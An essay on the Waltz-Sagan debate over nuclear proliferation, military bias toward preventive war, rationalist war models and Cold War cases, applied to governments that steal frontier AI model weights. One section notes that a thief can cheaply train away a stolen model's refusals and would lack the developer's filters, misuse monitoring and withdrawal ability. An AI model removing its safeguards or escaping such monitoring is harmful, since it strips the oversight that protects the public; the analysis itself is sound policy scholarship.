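# Military organizational biases toward preventive war and state AI programs

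## The debate over the spread of dangerous weapons, and why stolen AI models reopen it

An organizational bias is a tendency in an organization's judgments that comes from its training, routines and interests rather than the facts of the case. In the 1990s Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that armed forces have several such biases, and that these make nuclear weapons more dangerous than theories of deterrence usually imply. Civilian control is the power of political leaders outside the armed forces to decide on the use of force and check military plans. Without strong civilian control, Sagan argued, officers tend to favor preventive war, an attack begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. In his account, they also favor offensive doctrines, which rely on striking first or taking the initiative, and neglect the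 safety of their weapons and the survivability of their forces, meaning their ability to keep working after an enemy attack.

Sagan was answering Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known theorists of international relations. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* presented their essays together in 1995, and a revised edition added a chapter on India and Pakistan. Waltz was a proliferation optimist, meaning he expected the spread of a powerful weapon to make war less likely, while Sagan is a proliferation pessimist who expects it to make war more likely.

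A government that wants a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, could steal a developer's copy instead of building its own. This would raise much the same question that divided Waltz and Sagan, whether the agency that ended up with the copy would handle it carefully, except that this agency would be running something it had not made.

### Waltz: the danger itself makes states careful

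Waltz started from structural realism, the theory that states, having no authority above them, act chiefly to survive, whatever their internal make-up. According to Cimbala's *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (2017), Waltz compared states to firms in a market. Firms must make broadly rational decisions to stay in business, and Waltz argued that international competition presses governments into similar habits. Cimbala thinks the comparison is wrong, because a few leading states set the terms of international politics, much as a few large companies do in an oligopoly. That is a fair criticism of the general theory, but the nuclear argument probably still holds, because it depends only on leaders not wanting to lose their cities.

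Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier paper that shares the book's main title, contrasted nuclear weapons with older wars. A government with conventional weapons could expect that even defeat would bring limited suffering, and the course of the fighting was hard to foresee, so governments gambled. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with little information because they expected an easy victory. When the other side has nuclear weapons, precise estimates stop mattering, because a leader who wonders whether an attack would mean losing two cities or ten already has reason enough to call it off. Waltz concluded that deterrence does not require certain retaliation, since an attacker who merely suspects that some warheads will survive and be fired back will hold off.

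A simple calculation, which is not Waltz's own, shows how small a chance of retaliation can make a first strike not worth the risk. If a successful strike is worth G to the attacker, and retaliation has probability p and would inflict a loss of L, the strike has a negative expected value whenever pL is larger than (1 − p)G. When L is a thousand times G, a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough. Waltz thought leaders did not have to make such calculations and only had to be "sensitive to costs", a phrase he took from the strategist Shai Feldman.

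The 1962 Cuban missile crisis is the test case. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 percent of them, but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz held that the remaining 10 percent ruled out an attack. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the revised book in The National Interest, disputes this. It argues that American leaders accepted the showdown knowing that it could lead to general war, and that without a settlement they would probably have invaded at the end of October, even though they believed some of the missiles would be working by then. If the review is right, fear of retaliation restrained American leaders a good deal but did not rule out an attack.

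If the obvious damage of a nuclear war is enough to deter states, it hardly matters who governs them. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz claimed that every new nuclear state, however bad its reputation beforehand, has behaved exactly like the old ones. He counted India and Pakistan among the pairs of states that the weapons had kept from war, which is generous, since the two fought for almost two months in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. An optimist can still point out that neither side escalated to a general war.

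### Sagan: organizations hold the weapons

Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, objects to the word "state" because military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, and a state cannot fear the consequences as a person can. He uses organization theory, the study of how large organizations behave, to explain why states depart from rational conduct. Leaders may intend to act rationally and still get bad results, because large organizations shape their beliefs, the options they are given and how their orders are carried out. Sagan does not claim that the leaders of new nuclear states are irrational or that their governments are weak, and he does not rely on the psychological objection that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability for deterrence.

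Sagan's chapter *More Will Be Worse* takes several ideas from that field. One is bounded rationality, the idea that an organization can learn and work out only so much, so it simplifies, searches where experience has taught it to look, and often takes the first option that seems good enough. An air staff asked how to stop a rival's weapons program will probably propose an air strike, and may stop looking once it has a workable plan for one.

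Routines are standard procedures that let many people act together without consulting one another on everything. A radar post will report a strange aircraft using the checklist it practiced last month, even if the checklist's writers never imagined the present crisis. Goal displacement happens when people focus on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of its purpose. For example, if inspectors grade a missile unit on launch speed, its crew may come to treat safety steps as delays.

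Organizations and their parts also pursue parochial interests, meaning their own power, size or autonomy. A bomber command, for example, might oppose spending on submarines that would protect the country better. Sagan, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, considers such conflict normal: sales departments quarrel with production departments, and doctors with hospital administrators, whoever holds the posts.

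All of this can happen even if officers dislike war. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, argues that militaries raise the risk of war as an unwanted side effect of protecting their organizational interests, for instance by favoring dangerous doctrines and force postures. He rejects the old charge that they start wars because war is their livelihood.

Parochial interest can also support the optimists' case. Waltz wrote in 1981 that soldiers with political ambitions at home care more about troops and squadrons than about nuclear weapons, which do not help them seize or keep power. Organization theory therefore does not lead to pessimism by itself. Its predictions depend on what a particular organization wants and what its people have learned to do, which will matter a great deal for agencies that are not armies.

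### The conditions for stable deterrence

Sagan turns the disagreement into something that evidence can bear on by listing what has to go right. Deterrence between two nuclear rivals is stable, in his account, if it meets three requirements:

1. Neither state starts a preventive war during the transition period, the time in which one state has a decisive capability and its rival is still building one.
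2. Both states build forces that can survive an attack well enough to strike back.
3. Neither arsenal is prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Optimists expect new nuclear states to avoid preventive war, protect their weapons from attack and prevent accidents, because all three are plainly in their interest. Waltz reasoned that a preventive strike that leaves the rival able to rebuild has to be repeated or followed by an occupation, and that striking a rival who may already have a bomb risks nuclear retaliation. He also noted that warheads can survive an attack because they are small, light and easy to hide. Governments have reason to prevent accidents because none wants to suffer retaliation after one of its own warheads goes astray.

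Sagan accepts that these are the state's interests but doubts that they determine what the organizations in charge will do. He argues that officers have five reasons, rooted in their training and duties, to view preventive war more favorably than civilians do. He also argues that militaries left to themselves may not build the forces most likely to survive an attack, and that complex organizations have accidents.

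Waltz's 1981 list of requirements for deterrence, unlike Sagan's, covers only the deterring state's own force. He wrote that part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, that it must not depend on early firing in response to what may be a false alarm, and that it must not be open to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz treated preventive war separately, as a temptation for the deterring state's enemies. (He distinguished it from preemptive attack, which a state begins because it believes its rival is about to strike.) Sagan's list makes the stronger state's restraint a condition of stability, so that state's officers need scrutiny as well as the newcomer's.

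A reviewer in The National Interest objects that if the trouble lies in vulnerable forces, accidents and poor control, as Sagan holds, then a world of well-managed arsenals would be safe, which is the core of Waltz's case. The reviewer has a point, since Sagan's argument is about management and does little to refute deterrence as such. But this weakens Sagan's position less than it seems to, because his main claim is that good management will often be missing. Many of the states that might acquire the bomb, he argued, have military-run governments, or weak civilian ones in which officers strongly and directly influence policy. The reviewer's deeper worry applies to Waltz as well. Even with perfect management, two deterred rivals might each press a dispute further, believing that the other will back down first.

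The two positions are also hard to judge against each other. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on arms control, called the debate a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. That is true of a claim that nuclear war will never happen, but less true of a claim about organizations, which researchers can check against near misses, rejected war plans and recorded advice before any catastrophe.

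### What a thief of model weights gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computing power. A developer produces these billions or trillions of numbers by adjusting them over weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. Nearly all of that cost goes into producing a set of files that would fit on a few ordinary disk drives. A thief who copies the files gets the finished capability without paying for the training run or the research behind it. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice the theft. Some developers publish their weights openly, and strangers download those models, run them and adapt them with a modest amount of further training, which shows that a copy is enough.

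The thief still lacks a good deal, starting with computing power. One copy of a large model may need only a server or a small cluster with the right chips, but running thousands of copies at once, for hackers, analysts or weapons designers, takes data centers. A state short of advanced chips would get rather little work out of the model. The thief also lacks the developer's engineers, who know the software that runs the model, the tools around it and its odd failures. Without them, and without the training data and code, the thief would find it hard to build a successor, and the stolen copy falls behind as the developer improves its own models.

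A thief who steals a model's weights gets only some of the developer's safeguards. A model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse the thief, at least until the thief trains the refusals away, which takes far less computing than training the model did. The thief does not get the filters that screen requests and answers, the staff who watch for misuse and for a model acting beyond its instructions, or the developer's ability to withdraw a model that misbehaves. Whether the new owner rebuilds these safeguards or does without them will depend on what the organization measures and whom it listens to, which is where Sagan's concerns apply.

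Theft also weakens some of Waltz's reassurances. He argued that a state able to produce nuclear weapons must have highly trained scientists and engineers, and that even a state that bought them would have to hire technicians to maintain them. He added that a weapons program needs competent teams for many years, which unstable governments seldom manage. These requirements tended to screen out states that lacked expertise or stability. A state AI program (the development or use of advanced AI models under the direction of a government agency) that begins with stolen weights skips much of that screening. Running a model at scale still takes chips and skill, but staff can learn to do this without learning how the model fails.

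Stolen AI models could also spread faster and less visibly than nuclear weapons. Waltz thought gradual nuclear spread was better than either no spread or rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. Once a thief has found a way in, copying a model's weights could take days. India and Pakistan announced their new status with nuclear tests in May 1998, but a government with a stolen model has strong reasons to keep it secret, so its rivals may misjudge which states have one.

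So Waltz's optimism does not carry over to stolen AI models without repair. Sagan's pessimism does not carry over automatically either. It depends on a chain of premises:

1. Armed forces lean toward preventive war and offensive doctrine, and neglect safety and survivability, more than civilians in their place would.
2. The agencies that would run a stolen frontier model share these biases.
3. Nothing in the state or in the technology checks the biases before they shape what the program does.

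The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Generals may have been no keener on preventive war than the politicians they advised. An intelligence service, which is at least as likely as an army to end up with stolen weights, trains its people for secrecy and patience and may have different faults. Political leaders might closely supervise such a valuable tool. Or the danger might be plain enough that even a biased organization takes care, as Waltz argued about nuclear weapons. That is harder to count on with AI, because Waltz relied on how easily anyone can picture a destroyed city, and nobody has an equally clear picture of what a mishandled AI model would do.

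## Preventive war, and five reasons officers may favor it

To judge whether officers lean too far toward preventive war, we need some idea of when such a war makes sense. If a perfectly rational government would sometimes start one, an officer who recommends it may be right. A biased officer would recommend it too readily, or for reasons that have little to do with the case at hand.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

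Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preventive war from preemptive attack by motive. A preemptor expects to be attacked at any moment. It does not want war but sees no way to avoid it, and hopes to gain the advantage of moving first. A preventer expects no imminent attack but wants war soon, a logic Levy sums up as "better now than later", because it expects to fight on worse terms if it waits.

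The difference can be hard to see from outside, since a state waging preventive war benefits at home and abroad if its rival seems to have started it. Levy's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. He also prefers the terms "preventive motive" and "preventive strategy" to "preventive war", because he knows of no war that this motive alone was enough to cause.

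Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived than face a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. For two states A and B, let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if B does, and let c_A and c_B be their costs of war, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division will hold if

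p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

If striking first raises A's chance of winning from 40 to 70 percent, for instance, a peaceful division can last only if the two sides' costs of war total at least 30 percent of the stake. Fearon doubts that this problem often occurs in its pure form. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views on the advantage of striking first. He considers preventive motives more common and more important.

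### Why a rational state might start one

War destroys things, so there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, even when one state is rising and the other is declining. The rising state does not want its rival to attack while it is still weak, and it could offer concessions, now and in the future, to prevent that. Fearon argues that war can still happen because the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. Once it is stronger, it will be able to demand more, and no authority above the two states can hold it to what it promised earlier. He calls this a commitment problem.

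His model is fairly simple. In every period the two states divide something worth 1. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights, in which case the winner gets everything from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a larger p₂ in all later ones. Both states value a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, and c is the declining state's cost of war. From the second period on, the rising state will demand as much as its rival will put up with, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ). The most it can do to buy peace is to give up its whole share in the first period. The declining state will attack anyway if

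δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 10 today. If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period and 0.2 in each later one, worth 2.8 in total. A permanent split of 65 to 35 in the declining state's favor would give it 6.5 and the rising state 3.5, and both would prefer this to war. But both know that in the second period the rising state could get 80 percent instead of 35.

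In Fearon's model, a declining state may attack even if it never expects to be attacked. Fearon stresses that it attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later. A stronger Russia might never have invaded Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary could not have relied much on a Russian promise to hold back. Neither side in the model is greedy or confused about the other's motives. In principle, a rising state can avoid such a war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as a way of doing this.

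Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism drives both preventive war and preemptive attack. This makes sense if losing a large first-strike advantage is itself a sudden loss of power.

Levy adds that a declining state has more reason to attack when it expects a large, fast and permanent shift in power, and less when it can find allies or build up its own arms instead. The motive is also stronger when the rising state would cross a threshold, most clearly the nuclear one.

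In Fearon's model a state's power rises on its own, as it might when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. If everyone can see the investment, the rival will attack before it takes effect, so a government that foresees this will not invest. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace. War occurs only when there is uncertainty about whether the other side is investing. A government that thinks it can hide a weapons program may try to present the finished weapon as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence, even against a state that has no program.

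*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at Glance, uses the example of Iran, which consistently said its nuclear program was peaceful but would have said the same if it were not. A government that steals a frontier model makes a similarly hidden choice. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's commitment problem to AI competition.

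The rising state's goals matter as well. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a later model in which the two states do not know whether their interests conflict. The declining state can then do better with limited containment short of war. Containment makes the rising state's cooperative behavior a more believable sign of good intentions. Preventive war is rational in this model only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

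A rational government therefore depends on estimates of whether the rival is secretly arming, how strong it will become, and what it wants. Leaders usually get these estimates from agencies, which, Van Evera notes, often control nearly all the relevant information on foreign and defense matters. Even if rationalist theory is right about when a state should attack, organizational bias can still distort the estimates its leaders use to decide.

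### Sagan's five reasons

Sagan's claim is limited to preventive war, and he gives five reasons to expect officers to view it more favorably than civilian authorities do. Waltz had dismissed the idea of a military bias because he believed military leaders are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan concedes that this may be true of military interventions in general. Van Evera also finds no clear pattern of innate military hawkishness, though he admits his count is back-of-the-envelope.

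One reason officers may favor preventive war is that they tend to believe war is inevitable in the long run, which makes "better now than later" very persuasive. Sagan attributes this belief to the kind of person who chooses a military career and to what the profession then teaches them. Van Evera reports a similar argument by the strategist Bernard Brodie, that people inclined to use force join the military, and that training and promotion reward martial virtues. Samuel Huntington, a theorist of civil-military relations, thought the opposite, that officers have been more dovish than civilians.

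Van Evera proposes a different mechanism, which he calls "blowback". Militaries stress threats to persuade civilians to pay for forces, and after repeating this long enough they may come to believe it. If he is right, the belief should be strongest where the military works hardest to shape public opinion, whereas selection and training should produce some of it in every officer corps. Under either explanation, the belief is tied to an organization whose business is war. Other agencies also select and train their people, but not necessarily to hold this belief.

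Officers also learn to work toward purely military goals. Their training teaches them to approach security problems with military logic, and their superiors give them strict operational objectives. Victory then means defeating the enemy, whether or not the war achieves its political aims or keeps its costs acceptable. So the diplomatic, moral and domestic political drawbacks of a preventive war probably matter less to an officer than to a foreign minister. Any agency with strict targets can lose sight of their purpose, but defeating the enemy is a specifically military target.

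Officers' preference for offensive and decisive operations also inclines them toward preventive war. An attacker can use its standard plans under conditions it controls and force the enemy to react. It may also lose fewer people by concentrating its forces, and it is more likely to end the fighting with a military result than a stalemate. Preventive war offers these advantages because the attacker picks the day and the targets. An air staff that has rehearsed a raid on twenty known sites has a detailed plan for it, but no comparable plan for ten years of containment. Most bureaucracies prefer to follow their own routines, but the preference for attack is specific to armed forces.

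Sagan says the remaining two reasons are not specific to the military. Like most organizations, a military plans one step at a time, so it works on the immediate plan for war and leaves postwar problems for later. A staff might settle the targets, tanker aircraft and rescue teams before anyone has planned who will govern the defeated country.

Officers, like most members of large organizations, also concentrate on their own narrow job, and managing the postwar world is the politicians' job. An officer may therefore see the postwar question but consider it somebody else's, whereas officers who plan one step at a time have not reached it yet. Eisenhower, a career general whose job as president included the postwar world, raised the question with a group of officers in 1954. He told them to imagine the Soviet Union destroyed, without government or communications and full of starving people.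 "Gain such a victory," he asked, "and what do you do with it?"

A civilian agency could therefore recommend a strike without having thought about what comes next, even if it neither believed war was inevitable nor preferred to attack. It might do so less stubbornly than an army, because some of its staff, such as lawyers, could work for private firms instead. Van Evera argues that military careers make people unusually protective of their organization, because officers can sell their skills to only one employer and most have to retire in mid-life.

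### What the biases do to a decision

An illustrative calculation shows how little bias it may take. Suppose a government decides by comparing the cost of war now with the cost of war later, multiplied by q, the chance it believes there is of a later war. It should strike now if

cost of war now < q × cost of war later

Suppose a state that goes to war now would suffer 30 units of military harm and 40 units of political harm, such as lost allies, condemnation abroad and opposition at home. If it fought a stronger rival later, it would suffer 100 units of harm.

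| Who is judging | q | Cost of war now | q × cost of war later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 0.4 | 70 | 40 | wait |
| Officer who thinks a later war very likely | 0.8 | 70 | 80 | strike |
| Officer who leaves out political cost | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | strike |

Either change alone is enough to make a strike look worthwhile. Leaving out the political cost lowers the value q must exceed for a strike to make sense from 0.7 to 0.3. Neither officer in the table wants war for its own sake or miscalculates, and the one who leaves out political cost agrees with the civilian about how likely a later war is.

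The comparison also suggests why Sagan's concession about force in general does not weaken his argument much. Once a rival has attacked, the chance of war is no longer in question, and fighting back usually does little political damage. An officer who overestimates the chance of war and ignores political damage will then give about the same advice as a civilian. The decision to start a preventive war, however, depends on just these two factors. Ignoring political damage makes preventive war look better than waiting, because a state suffers that damage if it starts an unprovoked war and mostly avoids it if it waits until someone attacks.

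Van Evera also reports that militaries tend in peacetime to be pessimistic about how a war would go, which should make them cautious. In the example, however, an officer who doubles both military figures but ignores political cost still advises striking at q = 0.4, because the comparison is 60 for striking against 80 for waiting.

The table doesn't establish that the civilian is right and the officer biased. The officer's q of 0.8 might be correct, since officers study the rival's forces for a living, and a belief that comes from knowing the facts is not an organizational bias. The formula also leaves out Fearon's main point, that waiting may lead to a worse peace even if no war follows. If that peace would cost the state 50, then with the civilian's q of 0.4 the expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, the same as striking. An unbiased civilian who expects an even worse peace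 should therefore strike.

Civilians may also have a bias, toward waiting. Levy notes that political leaders must face the political consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. Brodie thought that gambling on a speculative long-term gain was "normally most uncharacteristic of politicians". Levy is less sure, because people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and the leaders of a declining state are facing a loss. So a disagreement between officers and civilians does not by itself show which side is misjudging the case. It is more telling when officers recommend a preventive war without considering what happens after it, since that is an omission whatever the right value of q is.

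### Waltz's objection: the strike is not the end of it

Waltz argued against a preventive strike even early in a rival's program, when the rival cannot yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, because the attacker would have to repeat the strike or occupy the country afterwards. He thought either would be "forbiddingly difficult". Levy argues that if the rival can rebuild within a few years, the benefits may be too temporary to justify the risk.

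This argument is strong with the illustrative numbers. If the strike has to be repeated once at the same military cost, an officer who leaves out political cost and believes q is 0.4 compares 60 for striking with 40 for waiting, and should wait, as the civilian should. To keep recommending a strike, the officer would also have to overlook the repetition.

Sagan's reasons explain how that could happen. The plainest cause is planning one step at a time, because a strike five years later, unlike the first, has no date or target list. Officers who see their job narrowly leave the occupation, or at least the governing part of it, out of their plans. Purely military goals lead the staff to measure success by destroyed buildings, which it can count the next morning, rather than by how long the raid delayed the program, which it will not know for years.

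Waltz said that a strike must be repeated if it is "less than devastating", but an officer who prefers decisive operations may reply that the strike should then be devastating. Van Evera's list of military misperceptions includes the idea that conquest is easy and a tendency to underestimate the problems that follow victory. An officer who holds these views may take Waltz's argument as a reason for a bigger attack.

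Still, some officers would have to carry out the repeated strikes and occupations. An army that would have to supply the garrison has more reason to consider how many soldiers an occupation would take than an air force whose crews fly home the same night. Sagan expects parts of a military to have different interests, so Waltz's objection will probably persuade some services and not others, and the advice a leader gets may depend on which service gives it.

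Waltz has more trouble answering the belief that war is inevitable. Officers who hold it can recognize that a strike would have to be repeated and still think it worthwhile, because they see the alternative as a certain war with a stronger enemy. The belief also weakens his argument about the later stage, when the rival may already have a few warheads and, on his account, even a small chance of retaliation should stop an attack. An officer who is sure that war will come compares possible retaliation from a few warheads now with retaliation from many later. In the example, at q = 1, the loss is 100 from waiting and 70 from striking without retaliation, so striking is still better as long as the risk of retaliation adds less than 30. Deterrence as Waltz describes it depends on leaders thinking they can avoid catastrophe by holding back, and the officers Sagan has in mind do not think so.

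## What the record shows about officers and civilians

Sagan's strongest evidence comes from the United States between 1945 and 1954. He chose this case partly because it should be a hard test of his theory. American officers were professionals under firm civilian control, so if even they leaned toward preventive war, he expected officers elsewhere to lean further. The evidence from those years is good, but later cases are more mixed, and in several of them civilians wanted a strike while generals or intelligence chiefs objected.

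### Washington and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a top-secret report on postwar military policy. *More Will Be Worse* reproduces a passage in which they wanted the country ready to act abroad "to anticipate and prevent attack" and warned that reluctance to look aggressive should not let an enemy strike first. The passage is weaker evidence of a bias toward preventive war than it seems, because the chiefs were thinking of a moment when hostile forces were evidently gathering against the United States. Acting then would be close to preemptive attack, although they did not say how near the danger had to be.

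The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In April 1950 the drafters of NSC-68, a review of American strategy for President Truman's National Security Council, gave three arguments against a preventive nuclear attack:

1. It would probably not force the Soviet government to surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.
2. Many Americans would find it repugnant, so the government would struggle to justify it at home.
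3. Allies, especially in Western Europe, would feel the same way, which would damage relations with them and make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war.

The drafters left room for preemption by making an exception for a counterattack against a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". Two of their arguments concern the political costs that Sagan expects officers to neglect, but their first argument is a military one that any general could have made.

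Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a New York Times reporter that, given the order, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and added that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. Truman fired him in September 1950. After that, other officers kept such opinions private, but Sagan names six generals who sympathized with preventive nuclear war, among them Curtis LeMay and Hoyt Vandenberg. Some civilians agreed, including Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Sagan claims only that officers were the most numerous and persistent advocates within the government.

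The same officers did not always favor using the bomb. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both advised against using atomic weapons there. Sagan takes this as support for limiting his claim to preventive war, since a study of crises alone would have found little disagreement between officers and civilians.

Discussion of preventive war reached a higher level after Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. That August, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, sent the other chiefs a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis". He expected the Soviet Union to become able to destroy the United States, and wanted a decision before then so that American survival would not depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". If means short of general war failed, he wrote, the country would have to adopt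 "other measures". Twining asked for the military readiness to support such a decision but did not propose a date. Sagan calls this a recommendation for a preventive attack, and the phrase "other measures" is hard to read any other way.

In 1953 and 1954 officers at the Air War College worked on a study called Project Control. They proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe, dissolved the Cominform (a Soviet-dominated organization of communist parties) and gave up its alliance with China. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, welcomed the study enthusiastically in July 1954. State Department officials complained that it was "simply another version of preventive war". They had a point, because it is hard to imagine a Soviet government accepting those terms.

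Eisenhower also heard a briefing in mid-1954 from a Joint Chiefs study group. According to a memorandum from the time, the group's report pointed toward deliberately starting a war before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, rejected the idea as contrary to the principles on which the country was founded.

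By November 1954 the chiefs' position was calmer. Radford acknowledged to the National Security Council that official policy ruled out preventive war. But he warned that if the United States merely reacted to communist moves, it could expect a showdown by 1959 or 1960, and said the chiefs could guarantee success only if war came before the Soviets had "atomic plenty". The Berlin and Cuban crises lend this forecast some support, but the war did not come. That counts against officers who thought war nearly certain, though it does not prove war was never likely.

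Eisenhower refused for strategic and political reasons, not moral ones. He doubted that war was inevitable, because American nuclear forces deterred Moscow and he hoped that containment would eventually lead to the overthrow of the Soviet system from within. He expected even a successful nuclear first strike to start a long and costly conventional war. He also thought that victory would leave the United States with a dictatorial government and an isolationist public, unprepared to occupy enemy territory. Sagan's theory predicts that officers will neglect this kind of consideration. Still, Eisenhower saw some force in the argument for preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that, if the arms race became unbearable, the government might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment.

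Eisenhower had spent more than thirty years in the Army. If selection and training settled what officers think about preventive war, he should have sided with Radford. His refusal suggests that a person's current job matters more than the profession they came from, which fits Sagan's argument that officers treat the postwar world as somebody else's responsibility. Alternatively, soldiers and airmen may have learned different things. All six generals on Sagan's list came from the Air Force, as did Anderson and the staff of Project Control. Radford was an admiral, but he made his career in naval aviation. So the American evidence may be mostly about people who planned to win a war from the air and would not have had to occupy territory.

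### China's bomb and the civilians who wanted to stop it

Sagan presents American policy toward China's nuclear program in the early 1960s as a repeat of this pattern. In his account, senior State Department officials thought China would remain weak and cautious and that an unprovoked attack would hurt America's reputation. The Joint Chiefs thought a Chinese bomb would have a "marked impact" on American security. They considered a conventional strike feasible, but recommended also considering a nuclear one. But Sagan also says civilian leaders had no moral objection to a strike and approached Moscow about it. He attributes their eventual refusal to attack largely to fear of Soviet retaliation.

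Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found in newly declassified documents that much of the pressure for action against China's nuclear program came from the president and his civilian advisers. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the effort. Later that month the diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy that Washington and Moscow together could compel China to stop by "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In May Bundy proposed private talks on the problem to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who would not discuss it.

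Meanwhile, Paul Nitze, a civilian at the Pentagon, had asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might induce or coerce China to sign a nuclear test ban. LeMay answered for them in April 1963. Although he is on Sagan's list of generals sympathetic to preventive war, he called overt military force "unrealistic". He warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone, and said an attack would be hard to justify to international opinion. He was therefore weighing political costs that the theory predicts officers will ignore. However, LeMay was answering a question about a treaty signature, and one of his objections was that China might sign under pressure and then not comply. He might have answered differently if Nitze had asked only about destroying the facilities.

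Kennedy continued to pursue the idea. In July 1963 he instructed Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev, whose country shared a long border with China, was not interested. He made an argument close to Waltz's, saying that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained because whoever lacked them "was the one who shouted the loudest".

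At the end of that month William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack. Their December plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. By then the chiefs were also taking some initiative. In November their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, had circulated a paper on ways to prevent or delay the Chinese program, apparently by unconventional warfare, and the chiefs recommended an interagency group to study the matter. They were evidently not opposed to action, but they do not seem to have been ahead of the White House.

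In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against a strike. He argued that an attack would probably delay China's program by only four or five years, and that China might by then have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. He also warned that American intelligence might have missed some of the sites and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He was right to worry about the intelligence. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and believed they had found the reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. A plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans thought was behind schedule, had produced suitable material by mid-January 1964, and an attack on Baotou alone would have left that plant untouched.

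On September 15, 1964, the secretaries of state and defense, the head of the CIA and McGeorge Bundy agreed to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and President Lyndon Johnson approved. The approaching presidential election probably also influenced the decision, since Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. The officials remained willing to consider joint action with Moscow, so Bundy sounded out Dobrynin again, but Dobrynin seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16.

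Bundy claimed in 1988 that these discussions were only "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents contradict him, which is a reason to be careful with recollections in other cases. The main disagreement in this case was between civilians, with the president's closest advisers more attracted to a strike than the planner whose job was to think through its consequences.

### The Soviet Union, Pakistan and India

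In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, the Soviet Union considered destroying China's nuclear facilities. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, reported that the defense minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, pressed for an attack. According to Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, the air force went on alert and practiced bombing runs on targets resembling the Chinese sites, but the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, did not approve the plan. The evidence of Grechko's position is second-hand, and political leaders could have ordered the practice runs simply to frighten China. Sagan also credits an American nuclear alert with helping to deter Moscow. However, in a 2003 article, he and Jeremi Suri traced the October 1969 alert to President Nixon's effort to pressure Moscow over Vietnam, so its connection with China is doubtful.

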